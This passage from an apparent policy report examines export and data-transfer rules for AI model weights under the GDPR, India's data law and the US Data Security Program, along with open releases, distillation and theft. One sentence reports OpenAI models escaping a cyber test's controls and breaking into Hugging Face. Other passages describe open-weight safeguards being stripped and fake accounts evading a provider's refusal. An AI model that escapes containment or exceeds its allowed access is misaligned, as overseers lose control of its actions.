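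The hospital must then find out whether the model is anonymous. Pesch argues that the assessment of a fine-tuned model should concentrate on the data added in fine-tuning, which here means the letters. The hospital could give the model the opening lines of a letter and see whether it completes the rest. If the hospital tested 2,000 of the 200,000 letters at random and the model reproduced none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent, or 300 letters. A test of that size would miss such a rate about one time in 20. The EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for every patient, so the hospital should test every letter.

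Even a complete test shows only that the model resists the attacks the hospital tried. The EDPB notes this limit and expects authorities to consider technological developments too. An exported model could be anonymous on the day of the transfer but not two years later, after someone publishes a better attack. The hospital could not then recall the file, a problem it would not face if the model had stayed at home. Training methods that limit how much any single letter can influence the weights, known as *differential privacy*, would reduce the risk, but they usually make the model perform somewhat worse.

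If the hospital can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR's transfer rules do not apply. If it cannot, it has to use the ladder, and the result depends on the recipient:

| Recipient of the weights | What the hospital needs for the transfer |
|---|---|
| Hospital in Norway | Nothing beyond the rules for sharing data within the EU |
| Company in Japan | The adequacy decision is enough |
| US company certified under the DPF | The adequacy decision is enough if the certification covers the data |
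| US company without certification | Standard clauses or another safeguard |
| Company in India | Standard clauses or another safeguard |

The hospital would sign the standard clauses with the Indian company and assess whether Indian law lets the authorities obtain the weights under conditions that fall short of European standards. If it does, encryption offers little help, because the company has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The EDPB found no effective measure for cloud customers in the same position.

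Some promises in the clauses are also hard to keep when the data is in a model. A patient may be entitled to have their data erased, but the company cannot delete one letter from the weights as it could from a database. Pesch says that removing data from a trained model is possible but laborious, and that it can make other people's data easier to extract. The company also could not publish the weights, because the clauses restrict onward transfers and people who download a file from a public website do not sign the clauses.

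The GDPR's last-resort exceptions fit this case badly. Explicit consent would require the hospital to contact every patient, explain the risks and retrain the model without the letters of those who refused. Another exception allows some transfers for the exporter's compelling interests, but only if they are not repeated and concern a limited number of people, and 200,000 letters almost certainly concern too many patients.

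The hospital would do better to keep the weights in Munich and give the company access through an API. The hospital could then filter names and addresses out of the answers, limit the number of prompts and withdraw the model if a new attack appeared. An answer that still contained a patient's data could itself be a transfer, but a much smaller one. The EDPB observes that such filters may be ineffective against someone who has the model itself.

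### The danger of the model itself

In an adequacy decision, the European Commission assesses whether a country will respect the rights of the people in the data, not what a recipient could do with what it receives. This test suits personal data but gives odd results for model weights. A small model that drafts discharge letters may need a contract and a legal assessment before it can be sent to India, because it has memorized data about a few patients. The GDPR does not restrict the export of a frontier model that can find flaws in power-grid software if nobody can extract personal data from it.

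The countries the EU approves differ depending on whether the concern is privacy or security. Argentina, Brazil, Israel and South Korea have adequacy decisions but do not appear in EU001, the general authorization for dual-use exports, while Australia appears in EU001 but has no adequacy decision. The AI Diffusion Rule's list of trusted destinations for weights included Australia and Taiwan, neither of which has an adequacy decision.

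Some of the criteria would still be useful in an adequacy test for weights. A government that can secretly order a company to hand over personal data can probably order it to hand over a model too, and the Commission already examines such powers. It also considers a country's security rules, but only as protection for personal data. It does not test whether a particular data center could keep out a foreign intelligence service, which the AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions were meant to ensure. Under the DPF, an American company could receive the Munich model by certifying that it will follow privacy principles, without meeting any of those security conditions.

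## Restricted-country lists for data in India and the United States

India and the United States allow personal data to go to any country the government has not restricted, whereas the GDPR requires safeguards for any country the Commission has not approved. India has named no country so far, and its power to do so starts only in May 2027. The American list has six countries and has applied since April 2025. In one of the American rule's examples, it is illegal to license a Chinese company an AI chatbot that can repeat medical data from its training set.

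### Section 16 of India's data protection law

India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* is the country's first comprehensive law on personal data. Section 16 lets the central government "by notification, restrict the transfer of personal data" to any country or territory it names, according to the text reproduced in *Processing of personal data outside India*, a page from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India. The section also keeps in force any Indian law that protects data better or restricts transfers more strictly.

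Section 16 gives no criteria for naming a country and requires no assessment beforehand. The word "restrict" also lets the government impose conditions instead of a ban. The section does not mention what a foreign recipient may do with the data.

Under the government's draft of November 2022, officials would have assessed foreign countries and named those to which companies could send personal data, on terms the government would set. The draft had no equivalent of the EU's standard contracts for unlisted countries. With an empty list, companies could not have relied on the draft's transfer clause to send data abroad, whereas under the Act an empty list lets them send it to any country.

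The Act contains no explanation for the change, but it seems fairly clear that the government chose a restricted list to avoid two practical problems. Indian companies that use foreign cloud services constantly send data abroad, and under the draft they would have had to wait for officials to assess each destination. Technology companies had also objected to an earlier bill, withdrawn in August 2022, that would have made them keep sensitive data in India.

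### The start date and the empty list

Section 16 is not yet in force. The government brought the Act into effect in three phases, which ICAI's *Short title and commencement* lists by section:

| Start | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Definitions and the Data Protection Board |
| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, which help people give and withdraw consent |
| May 2027 | Most duties of companies, and section 16 |

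MYND Integrated Solutions' *Processing of personal data outside India* gives the last date as May 13, 2027. *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*, by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, gives it as May 14 because it counts from publication on November 14, 2025, a day after the date on the notification.

In June 2026, a partner at the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva said that India's DPDP Act had not specified any restricted countries (Deccan Chronicle's *DPDP Act Allows Free Overseas Transfer of Data* (2026)). A notification issued now to name such countries would not restrict any transfers until section 16 takes effect.

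Until then, transfers fall under rules from 2011 on sensitive personal data, a category that includes medical records. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a company may send such data abroad only if the recipient ensures the same level of protection. The company also needs the person's consent, unless the transfer is necessary for a contract with that person. These conditions apply to every destination, so the new law will loosen control of transfers unless the government restricts some countries. Companies will still need a lawful basis for sharing the data, usually consent.

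### Restrictions that need no country list

India can also restrict transfers without naming a country. The central bank has required payment companies to store payment data in India since 2018, and section 16 leaves that stricter requirement in place. The effect on health data is less certain. The legal publisher Conventus Law asks whether India's standards for electronic health records, which are only recommendations, also count as a stricter law. If they do, a hospital might have to remove details that identify patients, as the standards provide, before sending records abroad.

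The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), issued by India's information technology ministry (MeitY), add a condition for "significant data fiduciaries", organizations that the government singles out based partly on how much data they hold and how sensitive it is. According to CNBCTV18's *Government notifies DPDP rules, sets 18-month roadmap for data protection regime* (2025), these organizations will have to keep government-specified categories of data inside India. Other data can leave, subject to any further requirements the government sets on giving foreign states, or bodies they control, access to it.

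The government could therefore stop a large hospital chain from sending patient records to China without offending China by naming it. But the order would also block transfers to Singapore.

### The US Data Security Program

The United States has no general federal privacy law that limits exports of personal data, but the Justice Department runs the Data Security Program as a national security measure. The department's web page *Data Security* describes the program as "effectively export controls" and says foreign adversaries could use Americans' data to spy and to develop AI.

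President Biden ordered the program in February 2024, and the US Department of Justice published the rule in January 2025 as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). To show the danger, the department cites journalists who bought phone data from an American broker and traced up to 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly holds American nuclear weapons.

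*Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide from the University of Colorado Anschutz, lists the countries of concern as China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. This list is shorter than Country Group D:5 in export control. To add a country, the attorney general must find that it has seriously harmed American security and is likely to exploit the data, and the secretaries of state and commerce must agree.

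The program also applies to *covered persons*, wherever they are. The codified rule, the US Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, includes in this term:

- foreign companies organized or mainly based in a country of concern;
- foreign companies that such countries, or other covered persons, own by half or more;
- foreigners who live mainly in a country of concern, or who work for its government or a covered company;
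- anyone the attorney general designates.

This test depends more on residence and employment than on citizenship. A Chinese engineer living in San Francisco counts as a US person, and a Russian living in Germany can normally receive the data. Under the deemed-export rule, by contrast, the San Francisco engineer's Chinese citizenship could trigger a license requirement.

### How much data the program covers

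The program covers six kinds of sensitive data once the amount that one American party makes available to the same foreign party exceeds a threshold within 12 months:

| Kind of data | More than this many Americans |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 |
| Other biological data of this type, such as protein data | 1,000 |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
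| Health data | 10,000 |
| Financial data | 10,000 |
| Combinations of identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 |

If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. There is no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for sensitive data that a seller markets as belonging to government staff.

Encrypting or anonymizing data does not exempt it from the US restrictions. The US Department of Justice argues that anonymized data is rarely truly anonymous, because someone can combine it with another dataset to identify people. Even without names, it can reveal weaknesses in a whole population. The GDPR, by contrast, allows anonymous data to leave the EU freely.

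### Prohibited and restricted transactions

Americans may not engage in *data brokerage* with a country of concern or a covered person. The term covers selling data, licensing access to it and similar commercial deals in which the recipient did not collect the data from the people it describes. The program also bans employment, investment and vendor agreements that give covered persons access to bulk genomic and similar data.

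For other kinds of data, those three types of agreement are *restricted*, not prohibited. An American hospital could hire a Chinese company to store ordinary health records if the hospital followed security requirements set by the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, but it could not sell the company those records even if it met the requirements.

Americans may sell data to foreigners who are not covered persons, but the contract must forbid reselling it to a country of concern or a covered person. The seller must report any known or suspected violation within 14 days of learning of it or suspecting it.

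The main prohibitions took effect on April 8, 2025, and also applied to transfers under existing contracts. The Justice Department generally paused civil enforcement until July 9, except for egregious, willful violations (Mondaq). Duties to check partners, conduct audits and file some reports began on October 6. The program was still in the federal regulations in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

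### The chatbot that can repeat its training data

In the rule's example of prohibited data brokerage, the U.S. subsidiary of, say, a Chinese company trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans. Disclosing the data isn't the chatbot's main purpose, but the right prompts can make it do so. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent.

The Justice Department accepts that a license to use a chatbot does not necessarily give access to the training data. But this subsidiary knows, or should know, that customers can extract the data by prompting the chatbot. The parent did not collect the data directly from the patients, so the subscription counts as data brokerage and is prohibited.

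In this example, a developer whose model leaks data could break the Justice Department's rule by offering the model through an API, even if the weights never leave the United States. The Justice Department expressly declined to distinguish access from export, whereas the Commerce Department's cloud-computing opinions treated remote use as something other than an export. The Justice Department also published its definition of access and took comments on it before the rule took effect, which the Commerce Department did not do for its June 2026 order on Anthropic.

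The words "should know" make it risky for a developer not to test its model. If testing turns up patient records, the developer knows about the problem. But avoiding tests may still leave it liable, because researchers have shown publicly that fine-tuned models can leak their training data.

A developer that hosts its own model can refuse covered customers and filter the model's answers, although it is unclear from the example whether a filter would be enough. The developer loses that control if it licenses the weights.

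In another example, an American gambling company trains an algorithm that can reveal its customers' identifying data. The American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern licenses the algorithm in order to pass it to its parent, which then extracts the data. The department treats this as evasion, even though the license was between two American companies.

The examples are informational and do not change the rule's text, but the text supports them by defining access to include the ability to obtain data in any form, including through software. Because the program also rests on IEEPA, a developer might still argue, as Legion LegalTech did, that a model or its answers are exempt "informational materials". The department reads the exemption as covering only expressive works, such as films and publications, and not technical or functional data, so weights would be very unlikely to qualify.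 The argument is somewhat stronger for a chatbot's written answers, although the exemption also requires the material to exist in full at the time of the transaction.

Like the GDPR, the program restricts a model only for the personal data it can reveal, not for any other danger.

### One medical model from two countries

Suppose a hospital in Bengaluru and one in Boston each fine-tune an open-weight model on discharge letters from 200,000 of their own patients, as the Munich hospital did. Each model can reproduce the letters of 15,000 patients. Each hospital wants to license its weights, for a fee, to a company in Singapore and another in China. The table assumes that Indian authorities would treat such weights as personal data, which is not certain.

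| Sender | To Singapore | To China |
|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru, before May 2027 | Same level of protection, plus patients' consent or contractual need | Same conditions |
| Bengaluru, afterward, with an empty list | No restriction under section 16 | No restriction under section 16 |
| Bengaluru, afterward, if India names China | No restriction under section 16 | Whatever restriction India sets |
| Boston | Contract must forbid resale to covered persons and countries of concern | Prohibited without a special license |

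Boston also could not license the model to the Singapore company if a Chinese company owned half of it. Section 16 of India's data protection act has no ownership test, so Bengaluru could send the Singapore company the weights even after India had put China on its restricted list.

Patients' consent matters in India, but it does not exempt a data transfer from the US restrictions. The Justice Department refused to add an exception for consent because the program addresses a national danger that individuals are in no position to judge. It compared the program to export controls, which do not let a company decide for itself whether to send sensitive technology to an adversary.

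The result for Boston could change if the model could repeat only 300 letters. The hospital might then argue that it gave access to 300 people's health data, below the threshold of 10,000. On this reading, a model trained on 200,000 patients would have to reveal data on more than 5 percent of them before the rule applied. The Justice Department could instead count everyone in the training data. The example does not settle this, because it assumes that the chatbot can reveal data in bulk. If those 300 letters included genetic test results for more than 100 patients, the model would exceed the lower threshold on either reading.

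The Boston hospital could also pay the Chinese company to run the model, which would be a vendor agreement. This would be legal if the hospital met the security requirements and the model gave no access to bulk genetic data. In practice, it might be hard to let the company run the model while keeping it from reading the data the model had memorized.

A separate exemption covers de-identified data that a foreign regulator needs to approve a medical device. Boston could use this exemption to apply for approval in China, but not to sell a model there afterward if the model leaks its training data.

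### Whether a restricted list is worth having

A restricted list takes little work to set up. India did not have to assess nearly 200 countries before its companies could keep using foreign servers. Most trade also continues as before. An American company can sell data to a buyer in Singapore, Poland or Brazil under the same contract term, and none of those governments has to ask Washington for approval.

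The list of six countries alone does not show who the rules cover. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a resident of China owns half of a foreign company. Two of that company's subsidiaries hold 20 and 30 percent of another firm, which makes that firm a covered person. A seller can check the list in a minute but may need weeks to trace ownership like this.

Naming a country on a restricted list strains relations with it. The United States already had sanctions or other security controls on all six countries on its list, so adding them caused relatively little further strain. India has been more cautious. In 2020, it required government approval for investment from any country that shares a land border with it, which covered China without naming it. A government reluctant to name countries may leave a dangerous one off its list. The United States can reduce this problem by designating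 individual companies, which lets it stop one buyer in a friendly country without restricting the country itself.

Onward transfer is a more serious weakness. Section 16 does not require the Singapore company in the example to keep the weights out of China. The American contract term helps, but it applies to data brokerage, not to ordinary vendor agreements. In another of the Justice Department's examples, an American DNA-testing company stores its customers' genomic data with a foreign cloud provider, which hires people living in a country of concern to manage the database. Neither the storage agreement nor the hiring breaks the rule unless the American company set up the arrangement to evade it. The same gap would exist if an American company stored a model's weights with such a provider.

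India's list is empty, so it does not restrict transfers to any country. The *Deccan Chronicle* article calls for multinational technology companies to store data in India instead. That would protect against hostile countries that nobody had listed, but every company would have to pay for local storage. The government can also add countries to the list later. This may be enough for a continuing flow of customer records, because a restriction stops the next transfer, but it is much less effective for model weights, because a single transfer is enough to give the recipient the model.

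## Open release, distillation and theft

Most of the rules described so far apply to a developer or supplier that knows it is making a transfer and can apply for a license. But a model's abilities can also reach another country when a developer publishes the weights, a rival trains its own model on the model's answers, or someone steals the weights. Officials usually learn of these transfers afterward.

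### Two open releases in mid-2026

Z.ai, a Beijing developer, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, four days after the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), the model was released under the MIT license, an open-source license that lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the material if they keep the license notice. Downloaders can therefore pass the file on, as the American exclusion for published software requires.

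Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion process each token. It also lists a four-bit format for the weights, so the file should be roughly 1.5 terabytes. Downloading the file is easy, but just holding the weights in memory would take about 11 Nvidia H200 chips. Chip controls therefore still limit who can use such a large model, although a company without chips can rent them.

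Chinese open-weight models are widely used. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than a billion downloads, and about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were built on them. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare prices, so its figure probably overstates the Chinese share of all use, but it also excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own servers. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already common across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

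### How far open models trail closed ones

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It combined the results of many tests into one score, using a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. A model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so it should succeed about 91 percent of the time where the other has an even chance.

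By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it roughly six months behind. In cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about four months earlier. CAISI had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in May. The individual results vary much more than these totals suggest:

| Test (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
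|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairs to public software projects | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on known software flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The science test is now too easy to separate leading models. The gap is wide on the program-rewriting test, which CAISI keeps private, so developers cannot have trained on its answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test. A rule that exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, would therefore exempt different models depending on which tests officials chose.

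Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how long open models take to match a closed model's score. In November 2024 it estimated a delay of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many public tests, it found an average delay of about three months. Epoch's estimates are older than CAISI's and don't use CAISI's private tests, so the difference between them does not show that the gap widened in 2026.

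The available government assessment of Kimi K3 covers only cyber abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), scores K3 at 32 percent on building attacks on software flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself if someone gave it initial access.

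The institutes switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models for these tests, so ordinary customers get less help with attacks than the scores indicate. K3 and GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build attacks even with their safeguards on, and CAISI warns that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. A government can make safeguards a condition of offering a hosted model, but the condition is of little use once the model's weights are public.

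### What a control on first publication could do

A government could order Hugging Face to delete K3, but that would not affect copies on private servers or on websites in other countries. Developers also build new models from published ones. National Law Review mentions a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates and Singapore's national language model, both built on Qwen. To remove a model entirely, officials would have to find all the copies and derivatives and persuade the government of each country where they were held to act.

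After a model is published, a government can still restrict its own agencies' use of it or stop companies from hosting it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the American response as a mixture of procurement bans, technical defenses and support for domestic open models. These measures may reduce dependence on Chinese models in the United States, but they do not take a model away from anyone who already has it.

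A control on first publication would work while only the developer held the weights. It could give officials time to test the model and software companies time to fix flaws that the model can find. Some developers already leave a gap between launching a model as a service and publishing its weights, and officials could use that gap for a review. Moonshot offered K3 as a service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and the British and American institutes released their findings four days before publication. Z.ai launched its next model, GLM-5.3, as a service and promised to publish the weights two weeks after launch. A two-week review would be a small burden on these companies if officials met the deadline.

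However, neither institute had the power to delay a Chinese company's release. The Chinese government could gain that power under its draft catalogue, which would require a license before a developer first published a model as large as K3. How far officials could delay a release would depend on a procedure that MOFCOM has yet to define. A similar American rule could bind American developers, but foreign users could turn to Chinese models. The rule would also raise the First Amendment questions that the encryption cases left unsettled. The case for controlling publication is therefore strongest when the model is well ahead of every open one and both governments apply similar rules.

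In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights at that time. It argued that officials should consider *marginal risk*, the danger that publication adds to what closed models and other technology already make possible. It also recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risk grew. The AI Diffusion Rule followed this advice by exempting published weights. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American companies to release open models. The House committee's first recommendation in November 2026 was to build an American alternative to the Chinese open models.

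The agency gave its advice two years before a published model could complete a simulated attack on a company network. K3's results are the kind of evidence the agency wanted officials to watch for, but they do not by themselves justify a restriction, since closed models performed much better.

### The accusations of distillation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that about 24,000 accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the accounts also broke its terms of service.

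Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions, based on technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. It also uses the accusation to argue for chip controls, which it already supported.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarizes a September advisory in which the federal cybersecurity agency, the NSA and the FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

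China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said privately that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

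The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, however, while Anthropic had refused to serve the Chinese companies. In its reply, the ministry does not address the alleged use of fake accounts to get around that refusal.

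### How much ability distillation copies

DeepSeek published some of the clearest evidence that distillation works when it released R1 in January 2025. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The model solved 47 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics test after reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. It solved nearly 73 percent after training instead on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The second method needed much less computing power, not counting what was used to train R1.

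How much the exchanges Anthropic reported could matter depends on the stage of training. If each of the 150,000 it attributes to DeepSeek contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million tokens, about 0.002 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained R1's base model. Claude could not have supplied most of that model's general knowledge. But 150,000 exchanges are nearly a fifth of the number of examples in the R1 experiment, and the 13 million attributed to MiniMax are about 16 times that number of examples. This many answers could help considerably late in training, when developers teach a model to reason, write code or use tools.

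After reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents, Reuters similarly concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. K3's uneven results fit this conclusion. National Law Review reports that it topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, yet it was far behind the leading American models in building cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. American safeguards may have blocked the answers that would have taught K3 these skills, though Moonshot may also have spent less effort on them.

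The House committee goes further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To test this, researchers would have to retrain a model like K3 without answers from American models, which nobody outside the company can do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models is even weaker, because a developer can use distillation to catch up in one area while making its own advances in another.

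### Why a license rule on weights misses distillation

Distillation leaves the original weights on the developer's servers, so a license requirement for exporting them never applies. The AI Diffusion Rule left API access unrestricted, and its provision on synthetic data applied only when one model's data accounted for more than 10 percent of the training operations. Ten billion tokens copied from a model would make up less than 0.1 percent of a training set of 15 trillion.

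A license requirement for API access, like the one in the June order on Anthropic, would cover the exchanges themselves. But it would add little here, because the accused companies allegedly used false identities and resellers to get around a ban Anthropic already had. The requirement would stop honest foreign customers from using the model, while a determined distiller would look for another account.

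Other measures target the companies that do the copying. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) supports a House bill that she calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and Entity List sanctions against the Chinese developers involved. Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over the accusations. In November, the House committee again recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

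An Entity List designation can cut a company off from American chips and software, but Chinese developers already face restrictions on the best chips, and a designation cannot remove what a company's model has already learned. It might still deter companies that want foreign investors or overseas data centers. To justify a designation, officials would also have to show which company was behind the accounts, and most of the evidence belongs to that company's American competitors.

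Developers can act sooner by verifying customers, watching for unusual use and sharing information about suspicious accounts. Anthropic says it has done all three. But Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Blocking every fake account would not stop that trade.

### The theft of Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account, and prosecutors later raised the number to more than 1,000. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google used to train large models. They did not include model weights, but they would have helped anyone building a similar computing system.

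While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior post at one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential supporters that Zhisuan could replicate and improve on Google's system. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he had an intern use his ID card so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. Google became suspicious in December 2023, about 19 months after the copying began, and took his laptop on January 4, 2024, the day before he planned to resign (Tweak.dk's *Tidligere Google-ingeniør tiltalt for tyveri af AI-hemmeligheder*).

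A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria set those seven convictions aside because he found that the evidence did not show this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for stealing trade secrets. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient.

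Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing the decision on espionage. On October 19, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft: Zhisuan, the startup investor MiraclePlus, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan early funding in return for a stake, but MiraclePlus denies investing in it (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

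Export licensing would probably not have prevented the theft. Ding became a U.S. permanent resident in 2021, before he started copying files, so the deemed-export rule did not require Google to get a license to show him controlled technology. A limit on how fast data can leave a server, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would not have helped either. Such limits protect very large files, and training methods fit into short documents. At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of stolen material. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up about six megabytes, which could leave in under two minutes at the 63 kilobytes per second calculated earlier for a one-terabyte model.

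### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND proposed five security levels for developers. Each describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defenses should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Days of work and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled individual | Weeks of work and up to $10,000 |
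| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

An insider like Ding is roughly an SL3 threat. The two highest levels matter most for export control, because a government that cannot buy a model might try to steal it. RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

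When Anthropic adopted stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders from stealing the weights. It did not claim they could stop states that targeted the company specifically, or the most sophisticated insiders. That is close to SL3, but it leaves out some insiders. The assessment is Anthropic's own and more than a year old, and other developers may have been better or worse protected.

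Hansen recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cyber test and broke into Hugging Face. This was a failed test rather than a theft of weights, but it shows that a leading developer could fail to isolate its own systems. Governments that refuse licenses to careful foreign companies because of the risk of theft should apply the same scrutiny to how weights are stored at home.

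### What BIS can observe

BIS depends on different people for information about each kind of transfer:

| Transfer | Before it happens | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed export | The exporter's application | Records of both parties |
| Open release | Whatever the developer announces | The public file |
| Distillation | Reports from the developer, if it notices | A rival model with similar skills, which is weak evidence |
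| Theft | Reports from the developer, if it notices | The developer's records, if they are complete |

BIS has modest resources for an agency that oversees exports of everything from machine tools to chips. In 2024, it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026.

BIS can subpoena records and inspect exporters' books, and its agents can investigate crimes. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Exporters must keep records for five years. BIS officers also visit foreign buyers, normally with the host government's consent, to check that goods are where they should be. On such a visit, they can confirm that a rack of servers is still in a data center in Kuala Lumpur, but they can't rule out that someone has copied a file from it.

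BIS sometimes relies on promises instead. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the agency made some chip exports to China conditional on cloud companies' commitments not to transfer model weights trained on the chips. A company could break this commitment in minutes, and checking that the chips were still in place would not reveal the transfer.

The agency's powers also apply only if there is an export violation to investigate. BIS removed its entry for model weights in November 2026, so a thief who sent closed weights to an ordinary Chinese company might break trade-secret law without breaking the export rules. The FBI and federal prosecutors would then be the main enforcers, as they were against Ding.

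Requiring developers to report suspected theft and large-scale distillation would probably help BIS more than extra inspectors, because developers hold most of the evidence. The Justice Department's data program already requires sellers to report known or suspected violations of their resale terms within 14 days. A similar deadline for model developers would let officials warn other developers and look for the recipient's suppliers sooner, though it would not recover stolen weights. It would not have sped up Ding's case much, because Google took 19 months to become suspicious.

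## Restricted and approved lists compared

A country list cannot stop a thief or a distiller, because neither asks for permission. It does settle most ordinary transfers, such as whether a developer may store its model in Brazil or license it to a hospital in Singapore. Eight measures give very different answers to the four questions about item, transfer, recipients and timing:

| Measure | Item | What counts as a transfer | Who is free to receive it | When it binds |
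|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption exception (ENC) | Encryption products and nonpublic source code | Sending them abroad or on to a third country | Most private buyers, soonest in 36 approved countries | Since 2000, with changes |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Sending or storing them abroad, but not API access | Companies from the US and 18 approved destinations | Never enforced |
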